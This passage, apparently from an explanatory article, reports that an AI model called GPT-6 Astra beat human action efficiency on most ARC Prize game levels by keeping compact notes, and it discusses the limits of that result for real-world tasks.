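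With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. The model avoided long trial and error by keeping notes, in a compact notation of its own, on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

This is strong evidence that neural networks don't always need vast experience to learn a new task. As with people, though, this efficiency depends on earlier learning, which the action count doesn't include. The scores also don't show whether the model learned to explore well during pretraining or reinforcement learning.

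ARC Prize itself warns that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. A player sees the effect of each move and has no time limit for choosing the next one. A robot in a kitchen may have only a moment to react when a cup slips, and its logs may not show why the cup slipped.
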